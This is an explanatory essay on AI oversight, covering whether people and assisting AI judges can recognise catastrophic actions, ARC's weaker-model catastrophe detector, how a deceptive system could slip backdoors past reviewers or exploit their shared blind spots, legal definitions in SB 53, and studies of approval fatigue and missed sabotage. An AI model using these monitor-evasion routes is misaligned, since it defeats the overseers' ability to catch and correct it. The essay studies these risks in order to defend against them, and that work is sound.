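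The defender didn't find this reassuring, because people would rarely notice such attacks even if they were common. The critic suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognize, and settling disputed cases by running the code and attacking it. If the critic is right, people mostly fail because they don't find the flaw rather than because they can't understand it, but an overseer working alone still has to find it.

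More recent evidence comes from AI systems that check each other's answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers wrote out their reasoning and then gave a yes-or-no verdict, without seeing the right answer. They were better at confirming correct answers when the problems were easy, and they detected weak models' mistakes more easily than strong models' mistakes.

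This result suggests that mistakes become harder to notice as the system that makes them improves, as Yudkowsky's side would expect. But the checkers were AI models rather than people, and the mistakes were ordinary wrong answers rather than attempts to hide something. The result also doesn't show whether better checkers could keep up as the system improves.

### Approving or refusing what nobody understands

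Christiano illustrates the overseer's dilemma with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do.

The share of the benefit lost through caution can be much larger than the false-alarm rate. Suppose an AI proposes 100 improvements to an accelerator. The physicists understand 90 of them, all safe, and each would save $1 million. They can't follow the other ten, of which nine would save $100 million each and one would be catastrophic. If they refuse all ten, they avoid the catastrophe and reject only 9% of the safe improvements, but they lose $900 million of a possible $990 million in savings, or 91%. Caution sacrificed little in Ziegler's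 injury experiment, but here the safe proposals that people can't follow are also the most valuable.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI limited to plans people can check would lose nearly all its usefulness. He argues that if people can understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it runs, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that area. On this view, no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. His standard for checking is very high, though. People can often follow a proof they could not have found, and an overseer may be able to rule out a catastrophe without understanding every effect of a plan.

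Christiano also rejects the idea that the AI has to save the world with a single act. He thinks aligned AIs could make the world safer by advancing alignment research and by showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. He expects early AIs to carry out impressive projects by combining smaller tasks, at first in collaboration with many people. Overseers might then be able to check the work piece by piece and reject any part they couldn't follow, without losing the whole project. However, harm can also be spread across many small pieces.

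People lose even less by refusing if they can restrict the form of an action before the AI proposes it. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that most websites don't let visitors enter raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because harmful HTML is hard to recognize. Instead, they offer a simpler formatting language that allows bold text and links but little that could do damage. The owners lose almost nothing, because visitors rarely need more. Developers could similarly require an AI to write software only from components that engineers know how to check. This would be much less useful for the accelerator, because the AI's advantage there may come from physics that doesn't fit any form people already understand.

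Even if one developer accepts the disadvantages of refusing plans it cannot understand, others may not. Christiano and colleagues worry that choosing incomprehensible plans for their predicted results will be a very effective strategy for powerful AIs. Developers would then have strong incentives to build systems that work this way, and someone might deploy one despite a significant risk.

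## The view that people can recognize catastrophic actions only with help from other AI systems

A physicist who can't follow an AI's argument for a new accelerator could ask another AI to check it. Some researchers think people will have to judge powerful systems this way. For this reason, Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system under review.

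Google DeepMind takes a similar position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It expects a well-designed team of a person and an AI to outperform either one alone, because each can make up for the other's weaknesses. But it warns that the person might always defer to an assistant that offers a persuasive explanation, in which case there would be little point in including the person.

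### Knowing what the judged system knows

A team more competent than the system may still lack information that the system has. For example, an AI that has worked on a company's servers for a month may know that a certain setting switches off an alarm. A more competent team could miss this if it reads only the AI's proposed change. Christiano therefore added that the team would need a solution to the "informed oversight" problem, which is roughly how an overseer can learn what the system knows about its own action.

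One approach is to train the assistant on everything the system learns from. Christiano has described a model with two parts, a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that helps people evaluate them. Developers reward the planner for plans that people approve with the supervisor's help, and reward the supervisor for answering people's questions accurately. If the planner learns to plan years ahead, the supervisor has had the same opportunity to learn how such plans turn out.

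This makes the planner less likely to become too capable for the supervisor to judge. But when the supervisor answers questions, it may still not use information the planner has, just as the SmartVault's AI might not report tampering it had predicted.

The team also needs assistants it can trust. If every assistant had to be more capable than the system it reviewed, the team would need an even more capable assistant to check that one, and so on. The team can avoid this by starting with a weaker model it already trusts and making the review easier for that model.

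### A weaker judge with advantages

ARC takes this approach in its default design for a catastrophe detector. A stronger model suggests an action, such as a step in an engineering project, and a weaker, trusted model examines it. The weaker model has four advantages:

1. It gets more time to think than the stronger model, so it can examine each part of the action in detail.
2. It can question the stronger model about what each part is for and check the answers for inconsistencies.
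3. It can run its own experiments to test the stronger model's claims and look for side effects.
4. It can flag any part that it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

These advantages would help with the backdoor hidden in 400 lines of login code. A change of that size has 79,800 pairs of lines, too many for an engineer to consider but not for a model that can run all night. The weaker model could separately request explanations of why one line accepts keys of an unusual length and of what depends on that line, then compare the answers. It could also try thousands of malformed keys on a copy of the login system. If it still couldn't explain one of the lines, it would flag the whole change.

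The advantages would help much less with the nanobots. The weaker model might not understand the stronger model's answers about the proteins, and it couldn't safely mix them to see what happened. It could only flag the plan as something it didn't understand.

### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

ARC says this design could fail if the stronger model is much smarter than the weaker one, because it might suggest a catastrophic action that the weaker model doesn't recognize. How much this matters depends on whether the weaker model has a small chance of recognizing such actions or no chance at all.

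If the weaker model has only a small chance of recognizing a catastrophic action, developers might still be able to tell a deceptive system from a benign one by estimating how often each would set off the detector. ARC suggests that a thief skilled at tampering with the SmartVault's sensors might get caught only once in a trillion times, and that developers could measure and reduce even that chance. But if the weaker model has no chance of recognizing certain catastrophic actions, and the stronger model knows which ones, a deceptive system could take those actions while appearing benign.

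A detector that catches one catastrophic action in a trillion would be nearly useless to an overseer deciding whether to approve a single action. It could help developers choose which system to deploy, but only if they could estimate such tiny probabilities.

The detector could also fail by flagging harmless actions. ARC compares this to image classifiers, which attackers can often trick into giving almost any label to a picture. Some harmless actions might confuse the weaker model in a similar way, and some requests might lead even a benign system to suggest them. Suppose a benign system sets off 1,000 false alarms in a billion requests. If a deceptive system sets off the same false alarms and the detector also catches it attempting one catastrophe, developers would have to distinguish a system with 1,001 alarms from one with 1,000.

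### Actions selected to look harmless

ARC hopes to improve an imperfect detector by examining why an action looks harmless. The action may look harmless because it is, or because the stronger model chose it to look that way. ARC plans to distinguish these cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which roughly means checking whether a model produced its output through an unusual internal process.

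For example, two coding agents might submit equally tidy changes with equally convincing explanations. One agent fixed the login system. The other considered 50 versions of a backdoor, predicted how the reviewer would react to each, and submitted the one most likely to pass. The weaker model might find nothing wrong with either, but the computations that produced them would be different. If developers could detect that difference, they could reject the second change without finding the backdoor.

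This may be hard because honest agents also think about reviewers. A good engineer arranges a change so that a colleague can easily see it is safe. The detector would therefore have to distinguish an agent that helps reviewers see that a safe action is safe from one that makes a dangerous action look safe.

ARC admits that it doesn't currently know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but is almost never set off by a useful system. It hasn't made this research a priority, because it thinks researchers are more likely to get stuck on estimating how often a system would set off the detector. Its confidence in the remedy is therefore a judgment about future research rather than a result.

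### Experiments on assisted review

Researchers have tested simpler forms of assisted review on more ordinary mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code. To create test cases, they paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and record what they had done, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python programming experience, then reviewed the code for about 50 minutes per example.

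CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but these teams caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. Adding a person mainly reduced the number of reported bugs that didn't exist, which saves time but doesn't lower the miss rate.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed its criticism to a reviewer, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without AI help, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had reported a problem in. The code in the main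 experiment was also short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines, like the one in the login system.

In a later experiment, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, an older model. But the researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was right on 75% of them, so the participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, though not significantly better overall.

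Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with an AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. They found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The teams may have done well partly because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know, and it doesn't help anyone notice when the model is wrong about something they don't know.

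*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that dividing fact-checking between people and an AI was more accurate than using either alone. People and an AI each judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. They then kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and used the people's majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

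The effect of the AI's help depended heavily on how it was presented. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted people when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had become better at the task, this benefit disappeared, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

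The percentages imply that even the best combination got about 167 sentences wrong, including about 125 for which the researchers used the AI's verdict without a human check because it was confident. If an overseer sent people only the cases the AI was uncertain about, they would never see a catastrophic action that the AI confidently classified as safe.

Debate gives people a reason to question a confident answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about science and technology, one defending the true claim and the other the false one. About half of the 507 people in the five experiments started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI, which the researchers assigned to argue for one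 of the answers, did not improve accuracy. When groups voted after a debate, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding a discussion between a person and two AI models did not significantly improve accuracy.

Since there were two possible answers, 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing. The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges were right about 85% to 93% of the time on the same set of claims without seeing any debate. People would therefore have done much better by asking one of those models if they could trust it to answer honestly, but debate is meant for situations in which they can't.

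Other tests of debate have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did, but Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments.

These experiments all involved ordinary errors in code or factual questions, and none asked people to recognize a catastrophic action. A 2025 experiment by Engels and colleagues came closer, because one of its four games involved backdoors in code. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best when methods were compared at the same gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

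### When the assistant has the same blind spots

An AI assistant can make up for a person's blind spots or catch another AI's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of catastrophic actions, two reviewers will both miss 1% and three will all miss 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, no number of reviewers can bring the miss rate below 5%.

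A blind spot shared by the reviewers is a much worse problem when a system is trying to get a catastrophic action approved. If the system knows the blind spot, it can choose only actions that fall within it, and the reviewers will miss all of them. ARC worried about this case, in which the judge has no chance of recognizing the action. The system doesn't need to be smarter than its reviewers, since a copy of the reviewing model could work out what that model tends to overlook.

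AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. As a result, they overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve. If this continues, AI reviewers will become less independent of the systems they check as people come to depend on them more.

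Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. They calculated that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives this result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By the same formula, a thousand judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

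Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The researchers couldn't determine why, but disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers may explain some of the correlation.

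Training an AI assistant on the same data as the system it helps people check makes it more likely to have the knowledge it needs, but probably also more likely to miss the same things as the system. A very different assistant may miss different things but lack that knowledge. People can provide some independent judgment. In the fact-checking experiment, their accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. But they can't catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes if nobody asks them to look.

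Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes they share. Developers could make such examples for catastrophic actions by hiding backdoors in code, much as OpenAI's contractors hid bugs. They would know where each backdoor is, so they could count how many the whole team misses. But people can only plant dangers they already understand, so such a test could show whether the team would catch the login backdoor, but not whether it would recognize the proteins that make nanobots.

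## Whether people agree on which actions are catastrophic

Developers can test a judge by hiding backdoors in code only if they already agree that a backdoor is catastrophic. They can easily agree on this when the backdoor gives an AI control of its datacentre. But Christiano and ARC define "catastrophic" in almost the same words and still disagree about whether an ordinary car accident counts.

Christiano's example of a catastrophe in *Learning with catastrophes* is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. ARC considers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, and its example of a catastrophe is the destruction of all life on Earth.

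Suppose two overseers read the transcript of Christiano's crash, one using his standard and the other ARC's. Both know how fast the car was going and what happened to the pedestrian, but they disagree about whether the crash was catastrophic. If a fleet's records contain 20 such crashes and nothing worse, an overseer who flags none of them has a miss rate of 100% by Christiano's standard but has missed nothing by ARC's, which doesn't count any of the crashes as catastrophic.

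The two examples may conflict partly because they describe the accident differently. Christiano describes the driving as well as the collision. A useful car can always avoid speeding through a residential area, so a definition of catastrophe can include that. If the definition included every collision, no useful car could always avoid catastrophe, because a pedestrian may step out in front of it. Still, ARC's comparison with the end of all life suggests that it also has a much larger scale of harm in mind.

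### Judging outcomes and judging actions

No agent can always avoid catastrophe if the judge counts every disaster as a catastrophe, because some environments produce disasters whatever the agent does. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*. *Learning with catastrophes* assumes that some ways of behaving never produce a catastrophic transcript, and Shah called this assumption "somewhat strong". It fails if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer program could.

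For example, a judge might condemn every transcript in which a car's camera shows an injured pedestrian. In one possible environment, the pedestrian is already lying in the road when the camera switches on. The judge would condemn the transcript even if the car stayed parked and called an ambulance.

Shah suggested that developers could either limit what the environment can do or have the judge consider the agent's actions as well as the outcome. He suspected that a judge who considered actions would end up assessing whether the actions were "knowably going to cause something bad to happen".

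Another commenter objected that Christiano's judge already sees the agent's actions and condemns only catastrophically bad decisions. Shah replied that he knew this but wanted to know how the judge would have to work in practice, since someone would eventually need to build one. He also thought that judging actions changed the goal from preventing every catastrophe to training the agent to avoid those it could have foreseen. He called the new goal "robust corrigibility", which roughly means that an AI reliably tries to help people and keeps them in control.

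The commenter saw a good reason to accept the narrower goal. An agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort predicting and preparing for disasters instead of on its main task. The judge therefore has to decide when an agent is accountable for a disaster. Christiano's post doesn't explain how, and Shah thought it should at least have mentioned that the judge needs this ability.

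Careful people with the same evidence can disagree about whether an AI is accountable for a disaster, because they can disagree about how careful it should have been. Suppose an AI operates a dam and keeps the gates shut because its water gauge shows a normal level. The gauge has jammed, and the dam overflows and floods a town. A second gauge had given an odd reading that morning. One overseer thinks any competent operator would have compared the two gauges. Another points out that the second gauge gives odd readings every week and operators usually ignore them.

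Overseers also have to decide whose foresight matters. An AI that has studied every recorded dam failure might recognize a pattern that no engineer would notice. The overseers will excuse the AI if they ask what a competent engineer would have foreseen, but they may not if they ask what this AI could have foreseen. To answer the second question, they need to find out what the AI knew, which is the informed oversight problem again.

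### What the law counts as catastrophic

Legislators have to draw these lines in words that companies can follow. In California's SB 53, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are only part of the definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, the harm must also come from an incident in which a frontier model, one trained with a very large amount of computing power, does at least one of the following:

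- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't cover risks that meet these conditions if they come from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, or from lawful activity by the federal government.

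Christiano's car crash falls far below the threshold because it involves one pedestrian. But the law might not count even a much deadlier accident that a passenger would call a catastrophe. Suppose a frontier model driving a train misreads a signal and kills 60 people. An unintentional mistake of that kind probably isn't murder or assault, and the model hasn't evaded anyone's control.

Legislators also changed the definition while writing the law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that required death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowered the number of people to 50 but covered only harm from a "single incident".

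The second change could matter a great deal. Suppose an AI steals $5,000 from each of 300,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. Under the draft, the thefts could count together as one scheme. Under the final law, they would count only if the whole year of thefts was a single incident, because the threshold is 200,000 times the size of each theft. But a single attack that killed 70 people could count under the final law and not under the draft.

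Shlegeris's backdoor is harder to classify. An AI that secretly takes control of its datacentre has evaded its developer's control, but nobody has been hurt yet and there may be no damage. The law counts this as a catastrophic risk only if mass deaths or $1 billion in damage are now foreseeable, so an overseer would have to predict what the AI might do next. In the technical sense of "catastrophic", the loss of control can be enough.

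SB 53 comes closer to the technical sense in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. But the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore have to report a hidden backdoor before anyone is hurt. MultiState compared the reporting requirement in the earlier draft with a similar one in New York's RAISE Act.

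The law also lets large developers set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess those thresholds. Two companies could therefore comply with the law while using different thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, according to AGORA's text. This requirement does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

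A numerical threshold makes it easier to decide whether a past disaster counts as catastrophic. It is less useful to an overseer who has ten minutes to decide whether to approve a change to a login system, because the overseer would have to estimate how many deaths the change could cause.

### Catastrophes that depend on values

Two overseers could know everything about an action, including its likely consequences, and still disagree about whether it was catastrophic. Christiano listed several cases where this might happen in an online exchange with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were discussing which failures the word "alignment" should cover, and Christiano's cases included these:

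- An AI that doesn't understand consciousness runs simulations to keep up with its competitors. People would ultimately conclude that the simulations contained enough suffering to be a catastrophe.
- An AI has to decide how hard to fight for its users' values. It accepts a risk of extinction that they would consider unacceptably high if they thought about it carefully.
- Someone credibly threatens to blow up the world unless an AI gives them what they want. The AI gives in, and people would later regard this as a mistake.

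Christiano didn't count these questions as alignment problems, because people will face them whether or not they build AI. That may be a sensible way to divide up research, but an overseer who has to approve one of these actions still needs an answer.

The simulations involve both an unknown fact and a question of values. Suppose a company's AI simulates ten million customers to test a new product, and many of them behave as though they are in distress. Nobody knows whether they feel anything. Even if the overseers learned that the customers did feel distress, they might disagree about how bad it was. One might count an hour of simulated distress the same as an hour of human distress, while the other might think it matters much less. By the first overseer's standard, the AI has caused more than a thousand years of suffering in an hour.

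People can disagree about a risk of extinction even when they agree on all the numbers. Suppose an AI could stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill 100 million people, but the only method has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, using it would cause eight million deaths on average. An overseer who counts only people alive today would approve it, because it saves 92 million lives on average, but one who also counts everyone who might live in future centuries could call the same action catastrophic.

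A judge who waited for the outcome would usually see nothing wrong, because the method works 999 times in 1,000. Shah's question about what the AI could have known is more useful here, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the overseers know the exact risk, as the AI did, and still disagree about whether anyone should take it.

Suppose the person making the threat wants permanent control of the world's largest datacentres. One overseer thinks handing them over would be catastrophic because nobody could ever take them back, while the other thinks refusing would be, because the person might carry out the threat. If developers combine the two standards and forbid both actions, the AI can't pass. This is Shah's impossible task again, but here the overseers' values are part of the cause.

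### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers can measure agreement by asking several people to judge the same actions, but the percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when catastrophic actions are rare. Suppose two overseers review the same 10,000 actions and each flags ten as catastrophic, but only five actions are on both lists. They agree on 99.9% of the actions, even though each flagged only half of the actions the other did.

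Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each overseer flags 0.1% of the actions, so they would agree about 99.8% of the time even if they flagged actions at random. Their actual agreement rate of 99.9% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Kappa describes their disagreement much better than the raw agreement rate does.

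Raters disagree even about ordinary mistakes, as OpenAI's contractors did about some of ChatGPT's "flawless" answers. But those contractors were looking for errors, not deciding how bad an action must be to count as catastrophic.

Researchers could separate misunderstandings from differences in standards by explaining what each disputed action does and then asking the raters again. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether 20 code changes are catastrophic, but agree about 15 of them after someone shows them how each change works. In those 15 cases, at least one engineer had probably overlooked or misunderstood something. The other five may reflect a difference in standards, which more careful inspection won't remove.

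A written definition can also increase agreement, and Ziegler's team gave its labelers one for injuries. But people can agree about what a definition covers because its wording is clear, and still think it covers the wrong things. Two lawyers would both say that an attack that kills exactly 50 people and damages no property falls below California's threshold, even if they both thought the threshold was too high.

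### Whether agreement on clear cases is enough

Overseers may not need to settle the hardest cases if they can agree on which decisions are too dangerous for an AI to make alone. Another participant in the exchange with Bensinger argued that an AI should consult people before taking any of the actions on Christiano's list. Christiano thought an AI could mostly recognize when to consult people by using simple arguments about whether a decision was irreversible and how many resources it would use. For example, it takes little philosophical skill to see that an agreement restricting all your future actions is a big deal, even though working out which of these agreements are good could be extremely difficult.

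Bensinger was also fairly hopeful about simulations. He assumed the people involved would not deeply and permanently disagree about whether to avoid a high risk of harming simulated minds. He thought they might still disagree about exactly where to draw the line if they didn't simply stay well away from it.

This is a good reason to use a broad definition in training, as Ziegler recommended. For some actions, people need to agree only on what an AI must not do by itself. The two overseers in the pandemic example disagree about whether to take the risk, but they can agree that an AI shouldn't take it without asking. They can also both reject the datacentre backdoor without first agreeing about future generations or simulated minds.

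A broad definition of catastrophic actions rules out more safe and useful actions as more people contribute to it. Suppose ten overseers review 1,000 safe and useful actions. They all object to the same ten, and each objects to another ten that nobody else minds. A developer who follows one overseer blocks 20 actions, or 2%. A developer who blocks every action that any overseer objects to blocks 110, or 11%. The developer could block only the actions that most overseers reject, but would then approve some that one overseer considers catastrophic.

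The disputed cases may also become more common once developers train an AI to avoid the clear ones. Suppose 1% of the plans an AI considers are disputed, but these include many of the most profitable ones. An AI that searches for profitable plans will propose disputed ones much more than 1% of the time. People who agreed about nearly every action in a random sample could then disagree about much of what the AI proposes.

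Asking people to decide works only if the AI has time and can wait safely. An AI can postpone a simulation until its overseers have discussed it. But if someone threatens to blow up the world in five minutes, waiting for the overseers to agree may have the same result as refusing.

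## How well people spot harmful actions in practice

Even when overseers agree that a kind of action would be catastrophic, they still have to notice it. In 2026, several research groups and one large AI company measured how well people notice harm when an AI agent asks for permission or hands over finished work. They tested smaller harms, such as an email that sends out private data, or ordinary mistakes in code, and none tested an action that was catastrophic in the technical sense.

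### How often people say yes

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a figure of 93% and attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

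These figures don't measure how many dangers people miss. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows they are willing to disagree with Claude. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, and a single command gives them less to disagree with.

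Many users also let commands run without being asked to approve them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run automatically, and Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent in practice to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python". It says that people approve commands without fully understanding them because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

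Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain the information a careful person would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but even a careful reader can't tell what the script will do without opening it.

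Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. This may be because the heaviest users of agents both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

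### Requests that people should have refused

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so they knew which request the tester should refuse. Nothing dangerous would have run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused, a miss rate of 86%. An automated check that Anthropic had developed blocked 89% of the same commands.

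The result probably exaggerates how badly people do when they have something to lose. The testers were in a test environment, not working on their own projects, and approving the command had no consequences for them. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it gave no false-alarm rate for the testers. But a miss rate of 86% on commands that were meant to be obvious is hard to explain by indifference alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

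How people compare with automated judges also depends on who the people are. *AgentAuditor* (2025) used five experts in AI safety and security as its human baseline for judging the safety of agents' records. Its automated judge reached or came close to the experts' average on three collections of records.

People do better when their whole task is to decide what to approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

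Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and refused 8% of the safe ones.
- With the exact details of the action added, they approved 43% of the unsafe requests and refused 10% of the safe ones.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well, they approved 33% and refused 13%.
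- With the same facts arranged to show what the action would do overall, they approved 24% and refused 14%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two interfaces was small enough to be due to chance. The extra information took time to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the best interface. People who had every relevant fact on the screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

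People who don't work in software may soon supervise agents that handle their email, travel and money. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the request and refused about 6% of the actions that the day's tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

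Some of these misses may not be mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants approved it, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. The approval rate for the other six was 32%. But about a third of the participants let the agent read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet, though nobody had asked it to do either.

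Another group of 35 participants could write rules in advance that allowed each kind of action, forbade it, or had the agent ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond the task, many of these participants said yes, approving 67% of the requests. This doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless, because those who had forbidden an action were never asked about it.

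### Finished work that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a series of programming tasks and a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, leaving 61% unfixed.

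Participants usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. In 79% of the failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents didn't. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

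After seeing their results for the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the next round, up from 28% in the first. Their confidence hardly changed. It would be hard to give this kind of feedback for catastrophic actions, because an overseer can only learn from a miss if someone else notices it.

Clearer records don't necessarily help people find mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to check answers that an agent had found using a web browser. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

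The averages in the study imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a miss rate of 46%. The new display's small improvement came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers, none compared with two for the standard display. People's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the standard display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. The new display marked each requirement as met or not met based on the agent's own account, so when the agent was mistaken, people could see a green check mark beside the mistake.

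More time doesn't guarantee better results either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that 25 auditors with 90 minutes per record did not significantly beat chance. At a threshold that flagged 31% of honest records, they missed 49% of sabotaged ones.

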